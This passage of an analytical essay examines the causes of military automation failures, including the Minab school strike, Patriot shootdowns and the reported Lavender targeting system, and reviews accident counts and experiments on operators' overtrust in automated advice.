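Their decision is easier to understand if the warnings covered hundreds of targets, because a general warning does not reveal which building has become a school. They could still have left the outdated targets off the first day's list until somebody had checked them, but the process did not require this and made vetting optional. Like the Patriot's rules of engagement, these procedures were a specification written for people. Based only on leaks, the lack of a required check was most likely the main cause, with the stale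 record, the unconnected note, the commanders' haste and the staff's overtrust all contributing. The unpublished report could change that ranking.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the Iran war, a false intelligence report produced with the help of AI circulated across the US military, according to Lillis and Cohen (2026) in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning a response.

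It is unclear how the AI contributed to the error, so the cause is also unclear. A language model may have invented the cargo, since such models sometimes produce fluent statements that have no source. It may have mistranslated a document or confused one ship with another. Or it may have accurately summarised a source that was wrong, in which case the AI only passed the error on faster.

Any of these versions could involve a coding bug, but there is no sign of one. A specification for the reporting process could have required each claim to link to an original document and a second analyst to read that document before the report went out. This would probably have caught an invented cargo or a mistranslation, but it would have been less likely to catch a false source.

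Whether anyone overtrusted the AI depends on what the analyst could have checked. If the model gave no source for such a serious claim and the analyst passed it on, the analyst clearly overtrusted the model. The officers who received the report are harder to fault, because they may not have known that AI was involved. Planning a response to a possible nuclear shipment was also reasonable, provided that somebody checked the report before acting on the plan.

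### Lavender in Gaza

The disputes over Minab and the ship each concern a single error, while the claims about Lavender concern a known error rate that officers reportedly accepted in advance. Those claims come from *'Lavender'* (2024), an article based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, written by the journalist Yuval Abraham for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine.

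According to these officers, Lavender was a machine-learning system trained on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of those groups. The army set a threshold and treated those above it as suspects. Early in the war that began in October 2023, the system marked as many as 37,000 people.

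About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand and found that about 90 per cent were affiliated with the armed groups. The army then approved wide use of the lists. The officers described human approval as little more than a "rubber stamp". One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the person was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks.

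If the error rate was one in ten across all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 were marked in error. With a sample of 300, chance alone leaves a range of about 7 to 13 per cent, or some 2,600 to 4,800 people. The error rate would also have risen whenever the army lowered the threshold to get more targets, as one officer said it did, because people with lower scores were less likely to be militants. Any system of this kind also produces false targets when militants are a small share of the population.

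The Israeli military rejected this description and said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the conditions of international law and the army's own directives.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because one person could call a system that combines sources and produces a score a database, while another could call it a prediction system. They conflict over what analysts did with the result, and outsiders cannot settle that without records of individual approvals. The six officers' descriptions of their own work are significant evidence, especially as some of what they said reflected badly on themselves, but they are weaker evidence than a log of how long each review took and how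 often reviewers rejected a name.

The reporting does not tie Lavender's errors to a particular strike that investigators have examined, so the three questions apply only to the practice as a whole. Nothing suggests that the code departed from its specification, but the specification itself is more doubtful. One source told Abraham that the developers had included employees of the Hamas-run interior security ministry, whom the source did not consider militants, in the training data. A system trained on such examples will tend to mark other civil servants even if its code works correctly.

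The officers knew about the error rate, but if their account is correct, approving a target in 20 seconds was still overtrust, and the army had made it the normal procedure. A Patriot crew with a missile apparently a minute away may have to act on an alert that is right nine times in ten. An analyst reviewing a name on a list usually has longer and can consult other sources, so relying on the score alone is much harder to justify. The people who set the 20-second standard in practice bear more of the responsibility than the analyst who followed it. Checking that a target was male could catch women the system had marked, but almost no other kind of mistake.

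### How speed and volume weaken review

Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat who studies technology and conflict, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check that a target is legitimate. He also warned that when software combines most of the intelligence, one design flaw can cause outsized problems. Higher volume has a compounding effect that is easy to underestimate, because it adds targets while reducing the time to check each one.

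Suppose ten reviewers have 20 working hours each before a campaign begins. They can spend two hours on each of 100 targets, or 12 minutes on each of 1,000. Suppose also that 2% of the records are dangerously out of date, and that reviewers miss 10% of these in a two-hour review and half in a 12-minute review.

100 targets × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.2 mistaken strikes

1,000 targets × 0.02 × 0.5 = 10 mistaken strikes

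In a hypothetical case, the number of strikes rises tenfold and the number of mistakes fiftyfold. The real miss rates are unknown, but the example shows why a claim that software leaves the error rate per strike unchanged would need evidence about the reviews as well as the software.

A fixed site like the one at Minab can be checked weeks or years before an attack, so the pace of the strikes, a thousand targets in 24 hours, did not by itself force a hurried review there. The pressure seems to have come earlier. Staff added hundreds of locations to the potential target lists in the weeks before the war, according to a Washington Post account relayed in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, and it is unclear whether the school was one of them. Maven had reduced the time needed to prepare a target list from hours to minutes, but the cuts to the civilian-harm team had removed people who might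 have used the time saved.

Approving the 37,000 people Lavender listed at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours. Spending an hour on each person would take 37,000 hours, or roughly 220 people working full time for a month. That is a lot of trained analysts, but an army at war could have found them or approved fewer targets.

Some steps that once gave people time to object are also disappearing. Palantir's representatives told Rozouvan (*Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*) that parts of its platform can be automated so that a person approves a target and the system makes the remaining connections from sensor to weapon. More then depends on that single approval. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of such decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans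 can authenticate, critics warn*). Rules on human review have to specify what the reviewer must look at and for how long, or a 20-second glance would comply.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody checked, and that AI which copies existing procedures can make the same error faster. He thought checking the results afterwards mattered more than settling whether a person or a machine had decided. After Minab, the military completed the first two stages of its usual damage assessment within a week, but by early July it had not ordered the third, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. A US official told Cohen that the formal investigation was meant to replace that stage. But Central Command allowed only a handful of officers to see what the investigators had learned,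 while its commanders were still ordering strikes on Iran.

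## Counts of causes across many accidents, and the objection to single causes

Minab, Vincennes and Dhahran became well known because many people died and somebody investigated or talked to the press. Such cases cannot show how often each cause occurs. Researchers have tried to find out by counting the causes of accidents and errors in factories, hospitals, aircraft and spacecraft. In most of their results, specification errors outnumber coding bugs, but the numbers depend heavily on what each researcher counted and how far back they looked for a cause.

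### Counts from industry and spaceflight

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, analysed 34 incidents in which a control system failed, including amputations, gas releases and the listing of a drilling rig. HSE assigned each incident one primary cause, based on when in the system's life the mistake was made. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004) gives the share of incidents for each stage, from which the number can be calculated.

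| Stage | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

These stages record when a mistake was made rather than what kind it was. HSE's scheme would put the Patriot fault at Dhahran under "changes after commissioning", because programmers introduced it while modifying a weapon already in service. Coding bugs could therefore appear in two of the rows, alongside wiring mistakes and badly planned changes. Even if every incident in both rows were a coding bug, the total would be 12, fewer than the 15 for specification.

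The sample of 34 incidents is small. Even if it were random, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the specification share would run from about 27 to 62 per cent. It was not random, because HSE wrote *Out of control* (2003) to raise awareness through case studies of preventable defects. The incident analysis also dates from the first edition in 1995.

Robyn Lutz, a software engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, counted errors instead of accidents. Her 1993 study covered 87 safety-related software errors from the Voyager spacecraft and 122 from Galileo, all found in testing. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), a later summary with the same title as her paper, explains that she asked three things about each error: what was wrong in the program, what human mistake had caused it, and what weakness in the development process had made that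 mistake likely.

In answer to her first question, Lutz found that the software did not follow its functional requirements in 52 per cent of the Voyager errors and 47 per cent of the Galileo errors. The rest were omitted operations, wrong values for a limit, and mismatches between parts of the system. Her third question was why the errors happened. For everything except the mismatches, the main reason was that engineers had failed to recognise or understand the requirements, and in nearly half of those errors a requirement was missing. Someone who blamed code for about half of the errors after the first question would therefore blame the specification for many of the same ones after the third.

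Testers caught all of these errors before they could do harm. Tests based on a specification rarely expose mistakes in the specification itself, so the errors that survive testing probably include a larger share of specification errors. Leveson and Turner (1993) took a compatible view in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, based on expert judgement rather than a count. They considered the accidents, in which a radiation therapy machine gave patients lethal doses, unusual because coding errors were involved, and wrote that most computer-related accidents had come from errors in the requirements.

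Sammarco's *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (2005) cites a 1994 study by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie for an estimate of 2,000 computer-related deaths, which is best read as an order of magnitude. *MacKenzie (1994), "Computer-related accidental death" 요약 정리* (2018), a Korean outline of the study, shows that he sorted causes into physical faults, software errors and problems in the interaction between people and computers. The last group included military cases. MacKenzie concluded that a design flaw alone rarely caused a death, but he conceded that his data were inadequate and argued for collecting such data systematically.

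In a warning that fits the Patriot's history, MacKenzie added that people who believe a computer is safe may use it in ways that make it dangerous, while those who fear it may take the precautions that make it safe. A count of past accidents can therefore mislead anyone who relaxes because of it.

*Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* gives a newer count that includes some military systems. Prokop, NASA's technical fellow for software, worked with two assessment teams to gather 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023 in which software behaved unexpectedly. They judged that extra code could have averted 22 of them (40 per cent), and that this code was often missing because nobody had written a requirement for the situation. Ten (18 per cent), including Dhahran, were programming errors in the traditional sense. Two-thirds of the incidents involved spacecraft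 or launch vehicles, and only two involved missiles.

Other researchers might sort the same incidents differently. Hatanaka explains in *A Model-based Framework for Risk Assessment in Human-Computer Controlled Systems* that NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because a file of thruster data was in English units, although the interface specification required metric ones. This resembles the invented battery that confused knots with metres per second, and it is a coding bug if the test is whether software departed from its specification. Prokop did not class it as a programming error, but did class the loss of a military satellite that year as one, where an engineer had typed −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476 into a data file.

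The Ariane 5 rocket that broke up on its first flight in 1996 may have been misclassified the other way. Prokop counted it as a programming error because the software did not guard against a number too large for its new format. But Hatanaka notes that the function that failed was required for the older Ariane 4 but not for Ariane 5, and served no purpose after lift-off. That is a good reason to call it a specification error. Reclassifying both the orbiter and the rocket would leave the total at ten, but a few changes in the same direction would alter the share considerably.

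These counts provide little evidence about overtrust. The six incidents Prokop lists under operator input involved mistaken commands, and the errors Lutz studied came from tests. MacKenzie's category for human-computer interaction comes closest, but it is broad enough to include misread displays and mistyped instructions as well as misplaced trust.

### Twelve weapon cases

Applying the three counterfactual questions to the weapon cases gives a count that does include overtrust. The table leaves out the false missile warnings because they did not involve weapons, Lavender because it is a practice and not a single accident, and the report about the Chinese ship because the cause is unknown.

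| Case | Main cause | Contributing causes |
|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | False reports within the crew | Specification error in the displays |
| USS Iwo Jima, 1989 | Specification error | Exercise planning |
| Dhahran, 1991 | Coding bug | Specification error, late delivery of the patch |
| USS Missouri, 1991 | Specification error | Choice of automatic mode |
| A-6 hit by Yūgiri, 1996 | Order to fire given too early | None known |
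| Tornado, 2003 | Specification error | Failed IFF, missing communications, training; possibly overtrust |
| F-16 and Patriot radar, 2003 | Undetermined | Possibly any of the three |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Undetermined | Interference, misunderstood order, overtrust; possibly a coding bug or specification error |
| Lohatlha, 2007 | Mechanical failure | None established |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Misaligned launcher | Unauthorised launch; possibly overtrust |
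| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Overtrust, mainly in the organisation | IFF fault, poor briefing and training; possibly a coding bug or specification error |
| Minab school, 2026 | Specification error in the procedures | Stale record, haste, overtrust |

The totals depend on whether contributing causes count.

| Cause | Main cause only | Main or contributing | Including possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
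| Coding bug | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Specification error | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Operator overtrust | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Hardware, set-up, input data and other human error | 4 | 11 | 11 |
| Undetermined | 2 | – | – |

Overtrust looks as rare as coding bugs when only main causes are counted. Including contributing causes triples its number of cases, because it contributed to the F/A-18 shootdown and probably to the Minab strike without clearly being the main cause of either. Specification errors outnumber both in every column. The largest group in the middle column is causes outside the scheme, such as broken radios and misread screens, which contributed to all but one of the cases.

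Several of these labels are open to dispute. If the imprecise Patriot clock was a deliberate compromise, Dhahran was a specification error and no confirmed coding bug remains. Central Command stressed the failed IFF in its account of the Tornado, which would make that case a hardware failure instead of a specification error.

Counting deaths, as MacKenzie did, changes the order again. Using the UN figure of 157 for Minab, about 664 people died in the twelve cases. Vincennes and Flight 752 account for 466 of them, or 70 per cent, and neither had a coding bug, specification error or overtrust as its main cause. Cases caused mainly by specification errors account for 160 deaths, and the one coding bug for 28. Because a single airliner can dominate the total, death counts are a better measure of harm than of how often a cause recurs.

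### Which accidents reach the count

In eight of the twelve cases, a weapon or its user hit its own side or an ally. Only three involved civilians, and two of those involved airliners, whose loss no government could hide for long. Armed forces have strong reasons to investigate friendly fire, and they usually have the wreckage, the crews and the radar records. When a strike hits the wrong house in enemy territory, the attacker may never learn of the mistake. If the officers who described Lavender were right about its error rate, the system wrongly marked thousands of people, but no public inquiry has traced a strike to one of those errors.

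Unequal investigation can distort the ranking of causes. Suppose that overtrust leads to 100 wrong strikes on civilians and five on friendly forces, while coding bugs lead to ten and five. Overtrust is then seven times as common. If investigators examine 1 per cent of the civilian cases and 80 per cent of the friendly ones, they will find on average:

overtrust: 100 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.8 = 5 cases

coding bugs: 10 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.8 = 4.1 cases

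The two causes now look almost equally common. The real proportions are unknown, but any sample with this bias will undercount causes that mostly harm civilians.

Near misses are even harder to find in the records. Twelve of Prokop's 55 incidents were close calls, which NASA has good reason to document. The weapon table contains none, although Patriot crews came close to firing on at least two other Navy jets in 2003. If a system gives 20 false alarms and its operators reject 18, an accident count will include only the two they accepted. It will omit 18 software faults and the 18 good decisions that kept them from causing accidents, making the operators look more gullible and the software more reliable than they are.

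The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) says that industrial computer failures become public only when they are of general interest. Even official reporting varies. Sammarco gives 11 computer-related mining incidents reported in the United States from 1995 to 2001 and 71 in Australia. Different mines and machines may explain part of that gap, but differences in reporting could easily explain much of it.

The count also depends on what investigators examine. In a review of spacecraft accidents, Leveson found that several official reports implicated the software but never examined how it had been developed. A researcher who relies on such a report can record a software failure but has little basis to decide whether the code or its specification was wrong.

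### The F-15Es lost over Kuwait

Early attributions can also be wrong or too vague to use. Three American F-15E fighters went down in Kuwait just after 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, two days after the strike on Minab. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) stated that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. Readers could easily assume this meant a ground-based missile battery, as in the 2003 shootdowns.

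Two days later the Wall Street Journal, citing three people familiar with initial reports, reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and hit all three jets. The defence news site TWZ (2026) could not confirm this but found it plausible. Video showed one F-15E spinning down with its tail fins missing and its engines on fire. Larger ground-launched missiles usually do more damage, and the survival of every crew also suggested small warheads striking from behind.

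The two accounts may not contradict each other, because "air defences" can include fighters, but they lead to different classifications. A misidentification by a ground battery's software would belong in the table with the Tornado. If a pilot misidentified the jets by eye, the case might not involve automation. If the pilot relied on a radar display or a missing IFF reply, it might be partly a case of overtrust. In September, Valduga (2026) reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that the Congressional Research Service listed the jets as friendly-fire losses, which establishes whose side fired but not why.

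An American F-16 was lost near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. According to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026), a preliminary investigation blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". That description could fit a software fault, a bad identification rule or a pilot's mistake.

### The objection that a root cause is where the investigator stops

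HSE's *Investigating accidents and incidents* defines a root cause as "an initiating event or failing from which all other causes or failings spring", and adds that root causes are generally failings of management, planning or organisation. But an investigator can nearly always ask what produced that failing, and better evidence would not remove this difficulty.

The Patriot crew fired on the Tornado because their screen showed a missile. It showed a missile because the classification criteria were broad. The criteria stayed broad because nobody had tightened them for Iraq, even though tests had shown for years that the Patriot misclassified aircraft. An investigator who stops after the first answer reports an operator's decision, one who stops after the second reports a specification error, and one who continues reports a failure of Army management. All three reports can be true. If the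 cause reported depends on the investigator's patience or employer, a table of main causes partly reflects differences between investigators.

Nancy Leveson, a professor at MIT, has built an accident model around this objection. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), written under her supervision, applies the model to the Tornado shootdown. In the traditional view, an accident is a chain of failures, each causing the next. Leveson argues that people who trace such a chain backwards tend to stop at an operator, because it is hard to identify an event that caused a person's decision, even when the system's design or the organisation's culture shaped it. She also argues that a system can be unsafe even when every part is reliable, because the danger may come from how the parts interact.

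Her model, STAMP, treats safety as a problem of control. A system needs constraints, such as a rule that batteries must not fire on friendly aircraft, and a hierarchy of people and machines to enforce them. Orders pass down the hierarchy and information passes up. According to McCarthy, anyone or anything that controls a process needs a goal, a way to act, feedback and a model of the process. Most accidents happen when the controller's model no longer matches reality. Either somebody fails to enforce a constraint, by acting wrongly, too late or not at all, or others do not follow a correct order.

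The Tornado shootdown fits this description well. The Patriot crew had a goal and the means to act on it, but their only feedback was a symbol, an unanswered IFF challenge and a radio relay, so they believed a missile was approaching. Investigators using STAMP start with the hazard and the constraints, examine the physical equipment, and then work upwards, asking at each level why people's decisions made sense to them. They also check whether the system had drifted towards greater risk over time. The Patriot system had, as the original caution about automatic mode faded after 1991.

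This explains more than a single label does, but it has a weakness as a guide to which causes are common. Every accident involves some constraint that nobody enforced, so an investigator using the model will always find one, and the model's nine steps do not include ranking the flaws. The stopping problem also partly remains, because the investigator still has to decide how far up the hierarchy extends. A battalion, for example, sits below an army, a defence department and a legislature that sets the budget.

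### Ladkin's causal analysis of Dhahran

Ladkin (2015), in *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*, addressed the ranking problem with Why-Because Analysis. An analyst applies a counterfactual test, like the three questions used for the weapon cases, to each pair of events. The analyst then links the pairs that pass to form a graph leading back from the accident.

At Dhahran, the Scud was missed because of faulty tracking, which resulted from a miscalculation with two joint causes. The program stored time in a form unsuited to the arithmetic, and it used the time since the computer had started instead of, say, the time since the current radar scan began. Changing either would have prevented the error, because the crude time conversion did harm only over a long interval. Ladkin concluded that causal logic alone gives no reason to rank one factor above the other. Any ranking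 has to rest on something else, in this case what software engineers regard as competent work.

That conclusion is convincing, and it also applies to the twelve weapon cases. Putting the coding bug first at Dhahran relied on a judgement of this kind, that a careful programmer would have noticed the missing subroutine calls.

The analysis also shows how much a causal graph depends on its facts. Ladkin describes a Patriot missile that was wrongly aimed, but Alpha Battery never fired. He worked from GAO's report and did not include the inconsistent conversions that Skeel described. Including them adds a third possible correction, which is to use the same conversion throughout, even the crude one. The logic still holds after both changes, but the fuller account would give an engineer more remedies to consider.

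### Blame and the nearest human

In a related argument about responsibility, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a human operator takes the blame for the failure of an automated system that the operator only partly controlled, which protects the technology and its makers. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

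In several of the weapon cases, official responses faulted individuals. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer in charge after the F/A-18 shootdown, Iran blamed low-ranking personnel for Flight 752, and the Navy's summary on Gettysburg criticised the captain without mentioning the faulty IFF. *Machine Failing* (2024) compares four military cases, including Vincennes and the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, and argues that procurement officials and contractors made choices during software development that set users up to fail.

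But the pattern is not universal. Central Command decided against disciplining anyone for the loss of the F/A-18 and did not find the Tornado's crew negligent. The South African board ruled out human negligence at Lohatlha. After Minab, some officials reportedly blamed staff for trusting Maven too much, which spreads responsibility between people and software. Officials may sometimes find it more convenient to blame a machine. The nearest human can also be wrong. The Vincennes tapes showed the airliner climbing while the crew reported that it was diving, and poor displays explain only part of that error. Elish's argument is a good reason to keep investigating after finding an operator's error, but it doesn't justify assuming that the operator made none.

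### Why separate causes still matter

The best reply to the objection is that different causes need different fixes. A programmer can add a missing subroutine call, designers and commanders can narrow a classification rule, and trainers can teach crews to check a speed reading. Investigators who label all of these causes "inadequate control" must still separate them before anyone can act. This applies to STAMP too, since its last step is to make recommendations. Engineers must also separate causes in hazard analysis, when they look for dangerous conditions before an accident.

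The middle column of the tally has a practical meaning that the main-cause column lacks. Because every contributing cause was necessary to its accident, the column shows how many of the twelve accidents each kind of remedy could have prevented at most. Perfect specifications could have prevented six, eliminating overtrust three, and eliminating coding bugs one. Together they could have prevented eight rather than ten, because Dhahran and Minab each appear twice. Counting this way doesn't require anyone to decide which cause was the real one.

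Specifications cannot be perfect, though. Prokop's teams judged that in nine of the 22 incidents involving missing code, nobody could reasonably have known about the problem in advance. If the same proportion held for weapons, designers could have prevented only three or four of the six. Even that judgement depends on hindsight. Prokop puts the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes among the nine, although they began with a faulty sensor, and engineers know that sensors fail. The Tornado and Minab incidents look more preventable than average, since tests had exposed the Patriot's misclassifications and auditors had criticised the target database years before.

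The objection to single causes therefore shows that main-cause percentages do not measure how dangerous each kind of fault is. The kinds of fault can still be distinguished, and confirmed coding bugs are still a minority in both Prokop's incidents and the weapon cases. Choosing which remedy to fund first also requires knowing what each would cost and how many future accidents it would prevent. The British board's summary on the Tornado estimates neither for any of the candidate remedies, which included tighter criteria, a cockpit warning of IFF failure and a working radio link.

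## Experiments on when operators trust automated advice

Unlike accident counts, experiments also record when operators reject a bad output. Researchers give volunteers a task and an automated aid, plant a known number of errors in the aid's output, and count how many the volunteers accept. In the best designs, a second group does the same task without the aid, because people also miss things on their own. If both groups overlook four signals in ten, the aid has not made the volunteers' performance worse.

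Experiments on trust in automated advice can use almost any task with a right answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people accepted or flagged figures that an AI had extracted from companies' emissions reports, a task similar in form to approving entries on a target list.

### Missed gauges and wrong instructions

Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an early experiment she ran with Mosier and Burdick. Eighty students completed eight short flights on a simplified simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on the map. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always accurate.

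The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (errors of omission), while students without it missed an average of 0.18. Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (errors of commission), although the correct reading was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. The unaided students received no instructions, so there is no comparison figure for errors of commission.

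Students who used the aid still made fewer errors overall, averaging 11.33 per 100 events against 16.32 for those who worked alone. But 56 per cent of the aided students' errors (6.36 of the 11.33) came on the twelve events that the aid got wrong, where the unaided students made almost none.

The students underestimated the aid, believing on average that it announced 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. They still relied on it too much, so asking operators how far they trust a system is a poor substitute for watching what they do. Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds. In a follow-up with 144 students, adding a second crew member did not significantly reduce either kind of error.

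### Random advice in simulated strikes

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested trust in a robot's advice during simulated drone strikes. In each of 12 rounds, volunteers saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, half with a symbol for enemies and half with one for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteer had to remember which it had carried. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible, but in fact agreed or disagreed at random, gave its opinion. The volunteer could then change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

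| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy before advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, volunteers deferred to a talking humanoid in 67.9 per cent of disagreements and to a plain machine that displayed text in 65.1 per cent.

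Whether this was overtrust depends on what the volunteers had reason to believe. When two judges who make independent errors disagree, the one who is right more often is more likely to be correct. Someone who is right 65 per cent of the time should therefore defer to a robot that is right 80 per cent of the time, but not to one that is right half the time. In the second experiment, volunteers rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85. Given that belief, it made sense to change their answers, but they were wrong to believe the robot was better without good evidence.

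They also had no chance to correct it, because the researchers never revealed the right answers. Trust experiments usually reveal them after each decision, as *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* explains, and people then trust accurate machines more than inaccurate ones. The drone task resembles real targeting in this respect, though in few others, because an analyst who approves targets from a database may never learn which approvals were mistakes.

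Other experiments used tasks from actual weapon systems. Researchers tested a rough version of a decision aid for redirecting the Tactical Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile. More automation did not necessarily improve the controllers' performance, and the test revealed a potential for automation bias. In a separate experiment on planning Tomahawk strikes, people used the automation more often under time pressure but did not significantly change how they solved the problem.

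### Aircraft identification in nine countries and at West Point

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task closer to air defence. Participants had seven or ten seconds to use an aircraft's wings and tail to judge whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI, whether they described it as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

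People who knew the least about AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time after receiving AI advice. The rate was 25 per cent among those with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to overconfidence among beginners, who know enough about AI to be impressed by it but too little to see its limits.

The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because half of the advice was correct and changing an answer was often the right thing to do. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI correctly, so the top of the scale is based on few people. The results for participants who had done badly in the practice rounds are better evidence that knowledge helps. Of these participants, those with little AI background improved their answers in about half of the changes that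 affected accuracy, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with the most.

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took the same test. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to check the advice. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all rounds with an AI adviser, and the civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. In rounds where the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for differences between the groups.

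Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helped, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. In the five practice rounds they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52 per cent, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The adjustment includes practice scores, but five rounds measure skill only roughly, so some of the gap may still reflect ability rather than better judgement about AI.

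The same experiment appears to show widespread distrust. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, far more often than they followed wrong advice. Their counts suggest a different reading. The cadets' figure is 229 rejections in 516 rounds, and 516 is about the number of easy rounds in which cadets had any AI advice at all:

236 cadets × 5 easy rounds × 4/9 with an AI adviser ≈ 524

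About half of those rounds, some 258, would have carried correct advice. The 229 recorded rejections of correct advice must include many cases where cadets had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. If they began with the right answer as often as in practice, there were about 200 such cases. On the same assumption, cadets accepted roughly half of the correct advice that contradicted them and a tenth of the wrong advice. These rough estimates suggest that the cadets could tell good advice from bad fairly well.

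Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers had described the adviser as thoroughly tested. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made no significant difference.

Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied 62 US military cadets who worked for three months in a simulated command centre with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then faced a fictional war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their choice changed it again.

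The dilemma had no correct answer, so the cadets' changed answers show that the advice influenced them, not that they made mistakes. The experiment also had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, and some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. Still, being a machine gave the robot no obvious extra authority, so commanders who worry about automation bias should probably worry about confident human advisers too.

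### Reliability and monitoring

Automation ranges from software that only gathers information to software that also analyses it, chooses an action and carries it out. Across 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation, more automation tended to improve routine performance, with an average rank correlation of 0.51 on a scale from −1 to 1. Nine of the experiments also measured how well people performed when the automation broke down and they had to take over. They tended to perform worse with more automation, with an average correlation of −0.34.

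The loss seemed greatest when software chose the action as well as analysing information, perhaps because people who still choose for themselves keep better track of what is happening. But that result appears to rest on only two experiments. The failures were also complete breakdowns. A misclassified jet is harder to deal with than a breakdown because the screen keeps working normally.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in complex work, because they think simple and complex systems differ in kind. Their argument is a good reason not to apply the correlations to an air defence battery, but it is a weaker objection to the general pattern, which also appeared in Skitka's experiment.

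A similar trade-off can change the causes of the accidents that remain. Suppose that a weapon's software classifies 1,000 objects and that an operator who checks could detect 80 per cent of its errors from other information. Suppose also that every undetected error causes an accident. If *e* is the share of classifications that are wrong and *v* is the share that the operator checks, then:

all accidents = 1,000 × e × (1 − 0.8v)

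accidents from overtrust = 1,000 × e × 0.8 × (1 − v)

The remaining accidents come from errors that no operator could have detected.

| Software wrong | Operator checks | Accidents | From overtrust | Overtrust share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 28 | 8 | 29% |
| 5% | 30% | 38 | 28 | 74% |
| 1% | 90% | 2.8 | 0.8 | 29% |
| 1% | 30% | 7.6 | 5.6 | 74% |

If the operator keeps checking 90 per cent of the time, overtrust causes 29 per cent of accidents however good the software becomes. The share rises only if better software leads people to check less. Even then, the weapon may be safer overall. Between the first row and the last, total accidents fall by almost three-quarters, and accidents from overtrust also fall. But a modest improvement in software can do harm if it leads people to check less. In the second row, the software makes half as many errors as in the first, but accidents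 increase by a third.

There is some evidence that people check an automated aid less when it is more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. But the two aids differed in consistency as well as average accuracy, so the finding can't be used to estimate how much less an operator would check if a weapon's accuracy improved from 95 to 99 per cent.

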